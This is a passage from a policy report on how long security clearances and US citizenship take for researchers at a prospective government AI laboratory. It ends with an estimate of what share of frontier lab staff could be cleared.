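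Under these rules, agencies could adopt the Institute for Law & AI's proposal to treat past drug use more flexibly, since they already have discretion over old or occasional use. Clearing people who still use drugs would require Congress to change the law. Unless it does, staff who use drugs would have to stop before applying, and those who stopped only weeks before would have little evidence that the change would last.

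## How long clearing a research staff takes

A citizen who meets every guideline still has to wait for an investigation and a decision. In mid-2026, contractor employees waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a first Secret clearance. The government investigates so many people that 2,000 more researchers would add little to its workload. But the cases of staff who have lived abroad are likely to be among the slowest, which can take a year or more.

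### From sponsorship to the first day of classified work

If a private lab sponsored an American engineer for a Top Secret clearance on January 4, 2027, and each stage took the average time, the engineer would get a decision in early September. ClearanceJobs reports these averages from figures that DCSA gave an industry advisory committee.

| Stage | Top Secret | Secret | Engineer finishes the stage |
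|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 20 days | 21 days | January 24 |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days | May 1 |
| Adjudication | 126 days | 117 days | September 4 |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days | |

During initiation, the engineer fills in the questionnaire and the lab submits it with fingerprints. DCSA sends back about 3 percent of submissions, for example because the fingerprints are missing or the employer requested the wrong level of investigation. Rejections take an average of 12.5 days to resolve, according to the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials that oversees vetting reform. The investigation then takes about three months. More than half of the total wait comes after the investigation, when the file goes to an adjudicator.

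The official processing time runs from when the agency begins collecting information from the applicant to when it records the decision, so it leaves out time before and after. A company new to classified work must first get a clearance for its facility, and officials must check whether foreign investors own or control it. DCSA aims to finish those checks within 14 days in 90 percent of cases, but a lab that had to change its ownership arrangements would need longer.

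An engineer may also need approval for access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI). The Institute for Law & AI estimates that a Top Secret clearance with SCI access can take from six months to more than a year. Some agencies also require a polygraph. There appears to be no regularly published figure for the wait, so a laboratory could not plan around an official average.

### Why official figures range from 60 to 243 days

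Some official documents give a much shorter time. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* puts Top Secret-level cases at 60 days, down from 157. This figure covers only the investigation and leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, a method Congress established in 2004. The council has begun reporting on all cases instead.

| Average for Top Secret-level cases | Who is covered | Stages | Cases |
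|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | Everyone DCSA investigates, April–June 2026 | Investigation | Fastest 90% |
| 82 days | Everyone DCSA investigates, April–June 2026 | Investigation | All |
| 148 days | Executive branch, January–March 2026 | All | Fastest 90% |
| 227 days | Contractors, October–December 2025 | All | Fastest 90% |
| 243 days | Contractors, mid-2026 | All | All |

The council's main report for April to June gives 67 days, measured on the same basis as the 60-day figure. The 60 may describe the end of the quarter and the 67 its average. The Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* shows a similar gap for the previous quarter, when investigations averaged 90 days overall but were down to 57 by the end.

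The contractor figures of 227 and 243 days come from ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) and a later ClearanceJobs article. Only the second figure includes the slowest cases, so the 16-day difference does not show that the process slowed. Contractors wait longer than the government-wide averages, which ClearanceJobs attributes to the very large number of military recruits in those averages. Recruits are mostly young, so they usually have less history to investigate than a 40-year-old researcher.

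These averages are imprecise. In *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), a witness from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, told lawmakers that more than 60 percent of the 2024 timeliness data her office reviewed were inaccurate or incomplete. GAO also found inaccurate data for the Department of Energy, which would clear a national laboratory's staff, and a calculation error by DCSA. Eight months is a reasonable planning figure for an ordinary contractor case, but a difference of a week or two between quarters means little.

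### Why researchers who lived abroad wait longer

The change in reporting allows an estimate of how long the slowest cases take. If the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret-level investigations average 67 days and all of them average 82, the slowest tenth must average about 217 days. Adding the usual contractor times for initiation and adjudication brings the total to roughly a year. The true figure is probably higher, because cases that are hard to investigate are often hard to adjudicate.

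Researchers who have lived abroad are likely to be overrepresented in that tenth. An investigator can confirm a job in Texas with a phone call or a database search, but confirming five years at a university in Beijing may require finding people in the United States who knew the applicant there. Each relative, co-author or foreign employer on the questionnaire can lead to more questions. If officials object to those ties, the written exchange and any hearing take more time.

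There appears to be no published average clearance time for naturalized citizens or for applicants with foreign relatives. The delay also depends on the person's history. Someone who arrived from India at age six may be no harder to investigate than a colleague born in Ohio, while an American who spent eight years at a lab in Shanghai could be among the slowest to clear.

### The backlog and continuous vetting

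The number of unfinished investigations has fallen dramatically since 2018, though it rose again in 2026.

| Date | Pending investigations |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | 725,000 |
| September 2024 | about 290,000 |
| January 2026 | 98,000 |
| April–June 2026 | more than 152,000 |

Part of the inventory's decline since 2018 came from officials no longer counting periodic reinvestigations after early 2022. But the more recent improvement was real. The Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* credits DCSA's reforms with cutting the inventory by 56 percent between January and the end of 2025, and investigations became faster over the same period.

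The Performance Accountability Council gives two reasons for the new increase. The armed forces and other agencies asked for more investigations, partly for seasonal hiring and for positions that now require a higher level of vetting. Continuous vetting also produced more alerts that investigators had to follow up. These follow-up cases rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter, which accounts for about a third of the growth since January. The council's main report also shows an increase, but it gives a smaller inventory of 121,000 for the same quarter and does not explain the difference.

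Investigation times were still falling in spring 2026 despite the extra cases, but the council treats the inventory as an early sign of future delays.

Alerts rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025, according to Czyz. The computer system meant to help manage them was originally due in 2019, and the Defense Department now expects to finish it in fiscal 2027.

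A researcher can face delays even after getting a clearance. About 984,000 contractor employees are enrolled in continuous vetting, and an unresolved alert can stop an employee from moving to a new contract or a special access program. Contractors told DCSA that they had no reliable timetable for resolving alerts. Such delays would be a particular problem for an AI laboratory that regularly moved people between projects.

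### A staff of 2,000 researchers

If a government AI laboratory sponsored 2,000 citizens for Top Secret clearances at once, their investigations would equal about 1.4 percent of the roughly 142,800 Top Secret investigations of fiscal 2025. They would cost around $11 million at the 2023 price. DCSA conducts about 2 million investigations of all kinds each year, so its total capacity would not be the constraint.

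The laboratory would have a harder time than that percentage suggests. The slowest tenth of a year's Top Secret investigations comes to about 14,280 cases. If 1,200 of the researchers had simple cases and 800 had lived abroad or had close foreign ties, the 800 would add less than 6 percent to the government's difficult caseload, but they would be 40 percent of the laboratory's staff. If the simple cases took the average eight months and the difficult ones took a year or more, the laboratory would spend several months with only 60 percent of its people, and some teams might have nobody who understood a crucial part of the training code.

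Even if every clearance took the average time, the combined wait would be about 1,300 person-years. Staff could spend some of that time on unclassified work, but there would be little of it at a laboratory that classified its model weights and training methods from the first day. A laboratory that started with a small classified project could clear its staff in stages.

Automation is likely to help the 1,200 more than the 800. By mid-2026, 39 of a targeted 68 agencies used a DCSA service that adjudicates less complex cases automatically. It could give adjudicators more time for difficult files, but somebody would still have to judge whether parents in Beijing created an unacceptable risk. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a DCSA official's larger claims for AI. The official described using AI for many small decisions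 that then go to a human. Contractors' investigations still averaged 97 days at about that time, so the typical case does not yet take only hours from beginning to end.

Even a much smaller group awaiting clearance can leave an agency short of staff. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September 2026, while it was rebuilding its workforce after cuts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

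### Interim clearances and priority handling

Interim clearances, which agencies can grant while the full investigation continues, would let many of the 2,000 start work sooner. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* estimates that interim clearances can save months and finds that agencies use them unevenly, perhaps because agencies overestimate the chance of a later refusal. The Defense Department's very low overall denial rate supports that explanation for ordinary applicants, but it is a poor guide to the chance of refusal for people with family in China.

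The Performance Accountability Council tracks a broader category, preliminary determinations, which allow someone to start work before the final decision. These take an average of 24 days for the most sensitive positions, and about 80 percent of workers start with one. Only about half of agencies supplied data for the 80 percent figure, and workers who start this way do not always have access to classified information. A laboratory should therefore not expect 80 percent of its researchers to have classified access within a month.

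The main risk of an interim clearance is that the holder sees secrets before investigators have finished. If they later find a serious problem, the agency can withdraw access but cannot retrieve copied weights or make the holder forget a training method. A laboratory could reduce this risk by letting interim holders work on Secret test results while keeping them away from the weights. Interim clearances would do little for the 800 difficult cases, since agencies grant them only when the initial review raises no concerns.

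Priority handling could help them more. Agencies have sometimes cleared political appointees within days or weeks, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that other cases can also shrink from months to days when an agency head or the White House prioritizes them. An adjudicator is unlikely to spend 126 days working on one file, so much of that stage is probably time in a queue. A priority case would skip the queue but would still have to wait for foreign universities to answer letters.

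The institute warns that security offices may struggle to keep up this pace without more staff. Other applicants would also wait longer, including people the government needs for other urgent work. Pressure from the White House to approve 2,000 people quickly could make adjudicators less willing to refuse doubtful cases.

Hiring can be slow even with political support, as it was for Tech Force, a federal program that places technologists at agencies for one or two years. Agencies promised to process its clearances as efficiently as possible. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that the program had about 500 engineers by November 2026, roughly half its initial goal. Clearances may explain only part of the shortfall, since agencies also had to find the money and choose the candidates.

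### Reciprocity between agencies

Under reciprocity, an agency accepts a clearance that another agency has granted. Transfers within the Defense Department take about two days, so a laboratory under that department could quickly bring in someone who already held the right clearance. Transfers between departments are harder to predict. GAO reported in January 2024 that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had no reliable data on how often agencies accepted one another's clearance decisions.

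Intelligence agencies have a poor record of transferring clearances quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Reciprocity in Security Clearance Policy* quotes an old House Intelligence Committee complaint that transferring a clearance to the CIA took months, even for someone who would keep working in the same space. An agency that adds its own polygraph or SCI conditions can still cause such delays.

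Accepting an earlier clearance decision is fairly low-risk when continuous vetting has kept the file current, though the agency also inherits any mistake in that decision. Reciprocity doesn't help people who have never had a clearance, and that probably includes most researchers at a frontier lab.

### Clearing experts in advance

The Institute for Law & AI proposed in 2025 that the government avoid the wait by clearing people before it needs them. Experts from companies, universities and nonprofits would train together in a national AI reserve corps so that they could start work quickly in a crisis. They would serve for short periods as "special government employees", a status meant for people who work no more than 130 days in a year. They could keep their outside salaries, but criminal law would bar them from working on matters that directly affected their finances unless they received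 a waiver. An engineer with shares in a frontier lab might therefore be unable to evaluate that lab's model.

The 130-day limit makes the corps better suited to emergencies than to staffing a permanent laboratory. The corps could still help indirectly, because a member who later joined the laboratory full-time would already have a clearance that the laboratory could accept. The government would have to give reservists real duties that required classified access, since the Energy Department, at least, forbids clearing people just to create a pool of cleared workers. The government would also have to keep vetting hundreds of people who might never serve, and foreign intelligence services might take more interest in lab employees who had clearances.

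In March 2026 the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* proposed a similar "Tech Force Reserve" that would not interrupt members' private careers. President Trump adopted part of the idea in June, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the Office of Personnel Management 120 days, until October 3, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI* reads this as an implicit admission that the government cannot permanently employ all the AI specialists it would need in a crisis.

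As of early December 2026, the government appears not to have publicly announced that the reserve exists. The personnel office could have met the deadline by starting to plan, without enrolling anyone. The memorandum also does not mention clearing members in advance, the part of the institute's proposal that would save the most time. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the reserve "novel and untested" and lists clearance timelines among its practical problems. If the government waits for a crisis before sponsoring reserve members, those without clearances will need interim access or priority handling to avoid the eight-month wait that other applicants face.

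## How long a foreign researcher waits for citizenship

Non-citizens normally cannot get a security clearance, and a researcher born in France who is hired by a frontier lab in 2026 is unlikely to become a US citizen before 2034. A researcher born in China or India would wait until about 2036 through the faster of the two main green-card categories. In the slower category, someone born in India would wait until at least 2045. The law contains several shortcuts, but they either admit very few people or require joining the armed forces.

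### From a student visa to a green card

Many foreign researchers first come to the United States on a student visa, which lets graduates in technical fields work for up to three years after their degree. An employer can then petition for an H-1B, which normally lasts six years, though workers can extend it while they wait for a green card. None of this time counts toward citizenship, which usually requires five years with a green card, or three for someone married to and living with a citizen. Someone who started an American doctorate in 2018 may have lived in the country for eight years without beginning the five-year wait.

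Researchers mostly get employment-based green cards through two categories. EB-1 covers people with extraordinary ability, outstanding professors and researchers, and some multinational managers. EB-2 covers people with advanced degrees or exceptional ability. A researcher with widely cited papers has a reasonable chance at EB-1, but an engineer who keeps computing clusters running and has published nothing may have to use EB-2.

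For EB-2, the employer must usually first obtain a labor certification, which requires it to advertise the job and show that no qualified American worker is available. *Legal immigration in numbers* (Esterline, 2026) reports that the Labor Department was taking 336 days to process an application in October 2026, down from 501 in May. Researchers whose work serves the national interest can ask to skip certification, but they still wait in the same EB-2 queue.

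The next step in either category is a petition to U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS). Petitions took 6.4 months in fiscal 2025, according to Immi-USA's *USCIS Denial Rates and Processing Times in FY 2025*, but employers can pay for a faster answer. The researcher then applies for the green card, usually from inside the United States through a procedure called adjustment of status.

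### Country caps and the Visa Bulletin

The law provides at least 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, including those for workers' spouses and children. EB-1 and EB-2 each receive about 40,000. People born in any one country can ordinarily receive no more than 7 percent of the capped family and employment green cards. When demand from a country exceeds its limit, the State Department divides the country's share among the categories, so India and China each get about 2,800 a year in EB-1 and another 2,800 in EB-2. Either country can get more if applicants from other countries leave some unused.

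The cap depends on birthplace, so a Chinese-born Canadian waits in the Chinese queue. Married applicants can use their spouse's country of birth instead, so an Indian-born researcher with a French-born husband could avoid the Indian queue.

An applicant's place in the queue depends on the priority date, which is the day the employer applied for labor certification or, if it did not need certification, the day it filed the petition. Applicants can usually keep that date when they change categories. For example, an Indian engineer with an approved EB-2 petition and a 2022 priority date could qualify for EB-1 after publishing important work and go to the front of the EB-1 queue.

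The State Department publishes the cutoff dates each month in its Visa Bulletin. An applicant can receive a green card only if their priority date is earlier than the "final action" date for their category and country. The letter C, for current, means there is no queue, and U means no green cards are available (Grados, *Green Card en EEUU*, 2026). A separate chart of "dates for filing" lets people apply earlier, but only in months when USCIS allows its use (U.S. Department of State, *Visa Bulletin*, 2026). USCIS allowed it for December 2026.

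| Born in | EB-1 final action | EB-1 filing | EB-2 final action | EB-2 filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Feb. 1, 2023 | July 1, 2024 | Nov. 1, 2013 | Jan. 15, 2015 |
| China | Aug. 1, 2023 | July 1, 2024 | Oct. 1, 2021 | Jan. 1, 2023 |
| Most other countries | No queue | No queue | April 1, 2025 | March 15, 2026 |

These November dates come from NoticeWatch's *Visa Bulletin priority dates* (2026). Business Today's *US Visa Bulletin December 2026* (2026) reports that the December bulletin left final action dates unchanged for India, and Garcia's *Visa Bulletin for December* (2026) reports the same for most other countries. The Korea Daily's *Green Card Bulletin* (2026) describes EB-2 as frozen, and Business Standard's *US Visa Bulletin December 2026* (2026) reports little change in the employment categories overall.

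Cutoff dates can also move backward. India's EB-2 cutoff was July 15, 2014, in May 2026 and September 1, 2013, in June, so an Indian with a priority date in March 2014 could have received a green card in May but not in June. UT Southwestern's *July 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026) shows that the category was unavailable to Indians by July. It also shows no EB-2 queue for most other countries, so a French applicant in that category waits only a few months.

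### Why a newcomer's wait may differ from the age of the queue

India's EB-2 date means that people now reaching the front of the queue joined it about 13 years ago. Someone who joins today could wait a longer or shorter time, depending on how many people are ahead and how many green cards India receives each year. For example, if 28,000 people were ahead and India received 2,800 green cards a year, the wait would be ten years.

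The Indian EB-2 queue is far longer than that. In 2020 the Congressional Research Service estimated that an Indian joining it would wait 195 years. Nobody will wait that long, because people leave the country, marry citizens, move to EB-1 or die, and each departure shortens the queue for those behind. The estimate still shows that 13 years is a very optimistic assumption for a researcher who joins now.

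The queues could also speed up for a while. The State Department says its consulates are issuing fewer immigrant visas because of recent restrictions, and that it has moved some cutoff dates forward to use the year's full supply. Indian and Chinese applicants already in the United States may benefit if other people's visas go unused. But the department warned in December that it might have to move dates back if demand grew, or close some categories before the fiscal year ends.

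### Three researchers hired in 2026

Suppose a lab hires three researchers in June 2026, one born in India, one in China and one in France, who all already live in the United States. On December 1 it files either an EB-1 petition or an EB-2 labor certification application for each. The table assumes that every cutoff date stays as far behind the current date as it is now and that labor certification still takes 336 days.

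It also assumes that the green-card application takes 19 months. According to Border Crossing Law, a site that republishes official processing times, USCIS finished 80% of employment-based cases within that time. Each researcher then applies for citizenship 90 days before completing five years as a permanent resident, as the law allows. The naturalization application takes 9.5 months, the average for April 2026 in the Niskanen Center's *June 2026 Legal Immigration in Numbers Status Update* (2026).

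| Birthplace and category | Applies for green card | Receives green card | Becomes a citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, EB-1 | December 2026 | July 2028 | January 2034 |
| France, EB-2 | November 2027 | June 2029 | December 2034 |
| China, EB-1 | May 2029 | December 2030 | June 2036 |
| India, EB-1 | May 2029 | December 2030 | June 2036 |
| China, EB-2 | November 2030 | June 2032 | December 2037 |
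| India, EB-2 | October 2038 | May 2040 | December 2045 |

An average Top Secret case would add eight months, so even the French EB-1 researcher would not get a clearance until about September 2034. The last row is a minimum, for the reasons given above. The Indian and Chinese EB-1 researchers finish together only because their filing dates happen to match, and a small change in either queue would separate them.

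The five years of permanent residence are the largest part of the wait in every row except the last. Without a queue, the Chinese EB-1 researcher would save about two and a half years but would still not become a citizen until 2034. A lab that needed cleared staff by 2028 would get more help from employees who received their green cards in 2022 or 2023 than from anything it could do for this year's hires.

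### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The best-known recent change, a $100,000 H-1B fee, affects the start of the route. President Trump imposed it in September 2025, and the government has extended it through September 2027, according to Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026). The fee mainly applies to people hired from abroad, and employers can usually avoid it for foreign students who switch to an H-1B without leaving the United States. Frontier labs can afford $100,000 for a leading researcher, but they may hesitate to spend it on a junior engineer.

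Esterline reports that consulates issued 74 percent fewer H-1B visas in February 2026 than a year earlier. The fee is a likely cause, though consulates had also added social media checks and other vetting. The supply of future applicants is shrinking too. In October 2026, there were over 62,000 fewer active records of international students in science and technology fields than a year earlier.

The government also changed the H-1B lottery, which since February 2026 has given better odds to applicants who are paid well for their occupation. When the rule was still a proposal, Kraus pointed out that a mid-career event planner could outrank an early-career AI engineer who earned more. The Economic Innovation Group would instead rank applicants by actual pay, which it estimates would have raised the number of AI workers chosen in fiscal 2024 from about 1,000 to 3,330. Neither method shortens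 the green-card queue, because the lottery only determines who can start work.

Wealthy applicants can try the Gold Card, a program that speeds up a green-card application for $1 million plus a $15,000 processing fee. Kraus notes that Indian and Chinese buyers might still wait years because the country caps also apply to them.

A USCIS memo of May 21, 2026, made the green-card stage less certain. It describes adjustment of status as an extraordinary form of relief, and a USCIS spokesman announced that people in the country temporarily would have to go home to apply except in extraordinary circumstances. The memo is narrower than that announcement, according to JURIST's *US immigration memo directs most green card applicants to apply from abroad* (2026). Under the memo, H-1B holders may seek a green card while keeping their temporary status, but that status alone is not enough for approval,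 according to Alma, an immigration services company. Researchers on student visas are in a weaker position because those visas require them to intend to leave.

Bloomberg Government's *Trump Green Card Policy Shuns Decades of Legal Immigration Norms* (2026) predicted legal challenges to the memo. According to press reports cited in Forum Together's *Explainer Adjustment of Status* (2026), the administration was softening the policy after lobbying by large companies, including AI firms. A strict version could force researchers to leave their projects for months while a consulate considered their cases, and some might be unable to return.

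Other measures depend on nationality. President Trump restricted entry by nationals of 19 countries in June 2025 and extended the restrictions to 39 countries that December, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The list includes Iran but not India, China or France. USCIS then stopped deciding many applications from nationals of the listed countries who were already in the United States. A federal court in Rhode Island struck down these holds on June 5, 2026, and USCIS announced in *Court Order on Hold Policies* (2026) that it would comply while considering further review. An appeals panel later let the agency resume re-examining approved cases from people who had entered since January 20, 2021, according to Manifest Law (2026). An Iranian researcher who arrived in 2022 and already has a green card could therefore face a new review.

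Naturalization, the last step, has had the sharpest recent slowdown. USCIS completed an average of 26,138 naturalization cases a month from January to August 2026, compared with 85,154 in the same months of 2025. The number of applications pending for more than six months rose by 351 percent in the year to August. The 9.5 months in the timelines may therefore be too short for anyone applying now, though the slowdown is weak evidence about conditions in 2033.

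Denials made up more than 21 percent of completed naturalization cases in August 2026, up from 9 percent a year earlier. The share rose because approvals fell much faster than denials. Approvals fell from roughly 72,000 to 15,000, while denials, calculated from the percentages, fell from about 7,100 to 4,100. An applicant's chance of refusal may have risen, but the agency could also have been issuing denials while leaving approvable cases undecided.

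### Naturalization and green cards for national security

Congress has created a faster route to citizenship for people who have made "an extraordinary contribution" to national security or US intelligence activities. Under 8 U.S.C. § 1427(f), which dates from 1985, they can naturalize after one year of continuous residence instead of five. Intelligence, justice and immigration officials must all agree, and the intelligence and judiciary committees of Congress must receive notice before the person applies. No more than five people a year can use this route.

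The provision appears to waive only the residence period, so the applicant would still need a green card. It also rewards past contributions, so a researcher barred from classified work would have to qualify through unclassified work, perhaps by discovering a serious weakness in a military system. The government does not appear to publish how many people have naturalized this way.

The CIA has a separate authority to obtain green cards for people whose admission would serve national security or the intelligence mission. Under 50 U.S.C. § 3508, part of the CIA Act of 1949, its director, the attorney general and the head of the immigration service can jointly admit up to 100 people a year as permanent residents, regardless of the usual grounds for refusal. The limit includes immediate family, so 100 places might cover only 30 or 40 researchers. The authority is known mainly for resettling defectors,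 and there appears to be no public count of how many people are admitted under it each year.

A Chinese researcher admitted under the CIA provision would avoid the country queue but would still normally need five years of permanent residence. Officials could combine the two laws to make the researcher a citizen after about a year, but they could do this for only five people a year. That might be enough for a few people with irreplaceable knowledge, but not for a laboratory that needed hundreds of researchers.

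### Citizenship through military service

Military service can lead to citizenship much faster. During a designated period of hostilities, someone who serves honorably can naturalize without any minimum period of residence and, if they enlisted in the United States, without a green card. President George W. Bush declared such a period in 2002, backdated it to September 11, 2001, and set no end date. More than 100,000 service members have become citizens since then.

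Enlisting is the difficult step, because the armed forces normally accept only citizens, nationals and permanent residents. From 2009 to 2016, a program called Military Accessions Vital to the National Interest (MAVNI) also accepted people who had medical training or spoke needed languages and were in the country legally on temporary visas or under certain other protections. More than 10,000 joined. The Defense Department tightened its vetting in 2016 and stopped taking new applicants. Some recruits who had already signed contracts waited years for their background checks, and some lost their legal status while waiting.

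The law behind the MAVNI enlistment program still lets the military enlist people whose critical skills are vital to the national interest, if they will use those skills in their daily duties. The Defense Department could therefore recruit AI researchers without new legislation. Each military department can enlist up to 1,000 people a year this way before it has to notify Congress and wait 30 days. This is the only existing shortcut to citizenship with enough places to staff a large laboratory.

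The military program's requirements would discourage many researchers. Recruits cannot begin training until the military finishes investigating them, which could take longest for those with relatives in China. They would then owe several years of service at military pay. Because they would be soldiers, commanders could transfer them out of the laboratory unless the program guaranteed their assignments.

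### Private bills and proposals to change the caps

Congress can grant one person a green card or citizenship through a private bill, but both chambers must pass it and the president must sign it. Recent Congresses have enacted at most a handful of private immigration laws per two-year term. A private bill might work for one famous scientist with support in both parties.

Wider proposals would exempt certain researchers from the caps. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise on AI and defense, recommended making green cards available to everyone who earned a doctorate in science or technology from an accredited US university. The House passed a similar exemption in the America COMPETES Act in 2022, but negotiators left it out of the resulting law, the CHIPS and Science Act.

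Another approach would abolish the 7 percent per-country limit on employment-based green cards. The House passed a version in 2019 and the Senate passed a different one in 2020, but they never reconciled the two. Removing the limit would help Indian applicants most, but applicants from countries without long queues would wait longer unless Congress also increased the total number of green cards. An exemption for AI researchers would avoid that trade-off, though officials would have to decide who qualified as an AI researcher.

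Neither proposal would shorten the five years of permanent residence. At current processing speeds, a researcher who received a green card on January 1, 2027, would still not become a citizen until about July 2032. To help a laboratory open sooner, Congress would have to raise the five-person limit in the naturalization law or create a new route with a shorter residence period.

The case for shortening the wait is strongest for people who have already lived in the United States for many years on temporary visas, since investigators could examine that time as easily as time spent with a green card. For recent arrivals, a shorter wait would leave investigators fewer years in the United States to check. Faster citizenship also wouldn't resolve concerns about relatives abroad, so a Chinese-born researcher naturalized under any of these laws would still be reviewed for foreign influence.

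## Estimating what share of a frontier lab's staff could be cleared

A little under half of a frontier lab's researchers and engineers could probably get a full clearance, and perhaps 28 percent could get one and would agree to do classified work. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of either share, so both figures come from a calculation that relies partly on assumptions. Under other reasonable assumptions, the first figure ranges from 31 to 73 percent and the second from 12 to 59 percent.

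### What published sources offer instead of an estimate

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) comes closest to estimating this share. It warns that background checks might be impossible to complete for "a large fraction" of the people a national AI project would want to hire, because nearly 50 percent of top-tier researchers are originally from China. But that percentage comes from MacroPolo's worldwide sample, so it overstates the problem for a lab in San Francisco.

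*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the security consultancy Gladstone AI, quotes a senior researcher at a leading US lab who put the foreign-born share of frontier lab researchers at "well over 50%". The researcher added that a "pretty high portion" of lab employees were Chinese nationals. This is one person's impression, but it concerns lab staff rather than conference authors. Gladstone warns that a national project would have to decide what to do with researchers who fail its security checks, but does not estimate how many would fail.

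In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a former frontier lab employee who writes as jhallard says that a "meaningful share" of lab staff are on visas or have dual citizenship. Of these two groups, only the visa holders are ruled out for a clearance from the start.

### The calculation

The eligible share is the proportion of staff who would eventually get a clearance if everyone applied. It is the sum, over three groups, of each group's share of the staff multiplied by its chance of approval:

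Eligible share = (US-born share × approval rate) + (naturalized share × approval rate) + (non-citizen share × 0)

Non-citizens do not count toward the eligible share because a Limited Access Authorization is not a clearance. The usable share is the eligible share multiplied by the proportion of eligible staff willing to apply and serve.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
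| US-born share of staff | 30% | 35% | 45% | Studies of researchers' origins |
| Approval rate, US-born | 85% | 93% | 97% | Assumption, guided by agency denial rates |
| Naturalized share of staff | 14% | 20% | 33% | Assumption |
| Approval rate, naturalized | 40% | 70% | 90% | Assumption |
| Non-citizen share of staff | 56% | 45% | 22% | Remainder |
| **Eligible share** | **31%** | **47%** | **73%** | Result |

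In the central case, a lab with 1,000 researchers and engineers would have 350 born in the United States, 200 naturalized citizens, and 450 non-citizens. About 325 of the US-born staff and 140 of the naturalized citizens would get a clearance, for a total of about 465 people.

The US-born share is the best-supported input. The central figure matches the December 2025 conference sample, and the low figure is close to the 2019 sample and to CSET's study of leading researchers. The GPT-5 credits are weak evidence that labs employ proportionally fewer immigrants than the conference data suggest, and the high figure allows for that possibility. Even at the high figure, 55 percent of staff would be foreign-born, which only just fits the "well over 50%" that Gladstone heard.

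No comparable evidence exists for the naturalized share. The three cases assume that 20, 30 and 60 percent of foreign-born staff have become citizens. The central rate is nearer the bottom of that range because labs have grown quickly and naturalization is slow.

For US-born staff, the central estimate of the approval rate is close to the CIA's rate in 2014. The low estimate allows for denials over recent drug use, foreign spouses and long periods abroad. Even an approval rate of 97 percent would be too low if the Defense Department's overall denial rate applied, but a laboratory guarding model weights would probably vet staff more like an intelligence agency.

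The 70 percent approval rate for naturalized staff is based on two guesses, that three in ten have close family in China and that a quarter of those people would get a clearance. It also assumes that about 89 percent of other naturalized staff would get one. Three in ten is slightly below China's share of the immigrants in CSET's study, an older group that likely includes many naturalized citizens. The 25 percent figure is harder to defend, because the published hearing decisions leave out everyone whom the government approved without objecting.

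The low and high cases each put every input at the same end of its range, so the true figure for a typical lab is more likely to be near the middle. But a company that had mostly hired recent graduates might be close to the low case, and one with many researchers who had settled in the country 15 years ago might be close to the high one.

### Which input matters most

The naturalization rate has the largest effect on the eligible share. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

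| Input changed | Range tested | Eligible share |
|---|---|---|
| Share of foreign-born staff who have naturalized | 20–60% | 42–60% |
| US-born share of staff | 30–45% | 43–53% |
| Approval rate, naturalized | 40–90% | 41–51% |
| Approval rate, US-born | 85–97% | 44–48% |

The labs could determine the two most important inputs from their own personnel records. If a lab published the proportions of its technical staff who were US-born, naturalized and non-citizen, and they matched the central case, the range for the eligible share would shrink from 31–73 percent to 38–52 percent. Knowing the approval rates instead would narrow it to 38–65 percent. Planners would also benefit from knowing when permanent residents got their green cards, because some may become citizens before a laboratory opens.

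Visa data cannot replace those records. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the government approved 219 H-1B beneficiaries for Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. Like the visa applications, that count leaves out many non-citizens, and some of the 219 may have left the company.

The share will also change as labs hire. A federal judge vacated the $100,000 H-1B fee in June 2026, and court orders were still blocking its collection in late October, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. The administration has appealed. If the ruling leads labs to recruit more people from abroad, their eligible share will fall for several years, even though they will have more talent overall.

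The most useful missing figure on approvals is the rate for naturalized applicants, broken down by the country where their close relatives live. DCSA could publish it without identifying anyone if the groups were large enough. The rate should include applicants who withdrew, since they are as unavailable to the laboratory as those who were refused.

### A stricter rule and a looser one

Some officials might want to deny clearances to all naturalized citizens with close family in China. *America's Superintelligence Project* describes the reasoning behind such a rule. Intelligence professionals told Gladstone that Beijing pressures ethnic Chinese abroad, including some US citizens, by threatening their relatives' health care, careers or freedom. Other officials might want to admit non-citizens from allied countries on the same terms as citizens.

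| Rule | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rule | 31% | 47% | 73% |
| No naturalized citizens with close family in China | 31% | 45% | 65% |
| Present rule plus allied nationals | 37% | 55% | 77% |

In the central case, the stricter rule lowers the share of staff who could be cleared by only about two percentage points, because most of the people it targets would fail the ordinary process. Of the 60 Chinese-born citizens in a lab of 1,000, the ordinary process would clear 15 and the strict rule none. But those 15 might be unusually valuable, since an agency is most likely to waive a concern about foreign relatives for someone with rare skills. The loss is larger in the high case, which assumes that the ordinary process would clear 80 percent of Chinese-born citizens. A planner who thinks the present system is fairly lenient toward them should expect a ban to exclude many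 people who could otherwise be cleared.

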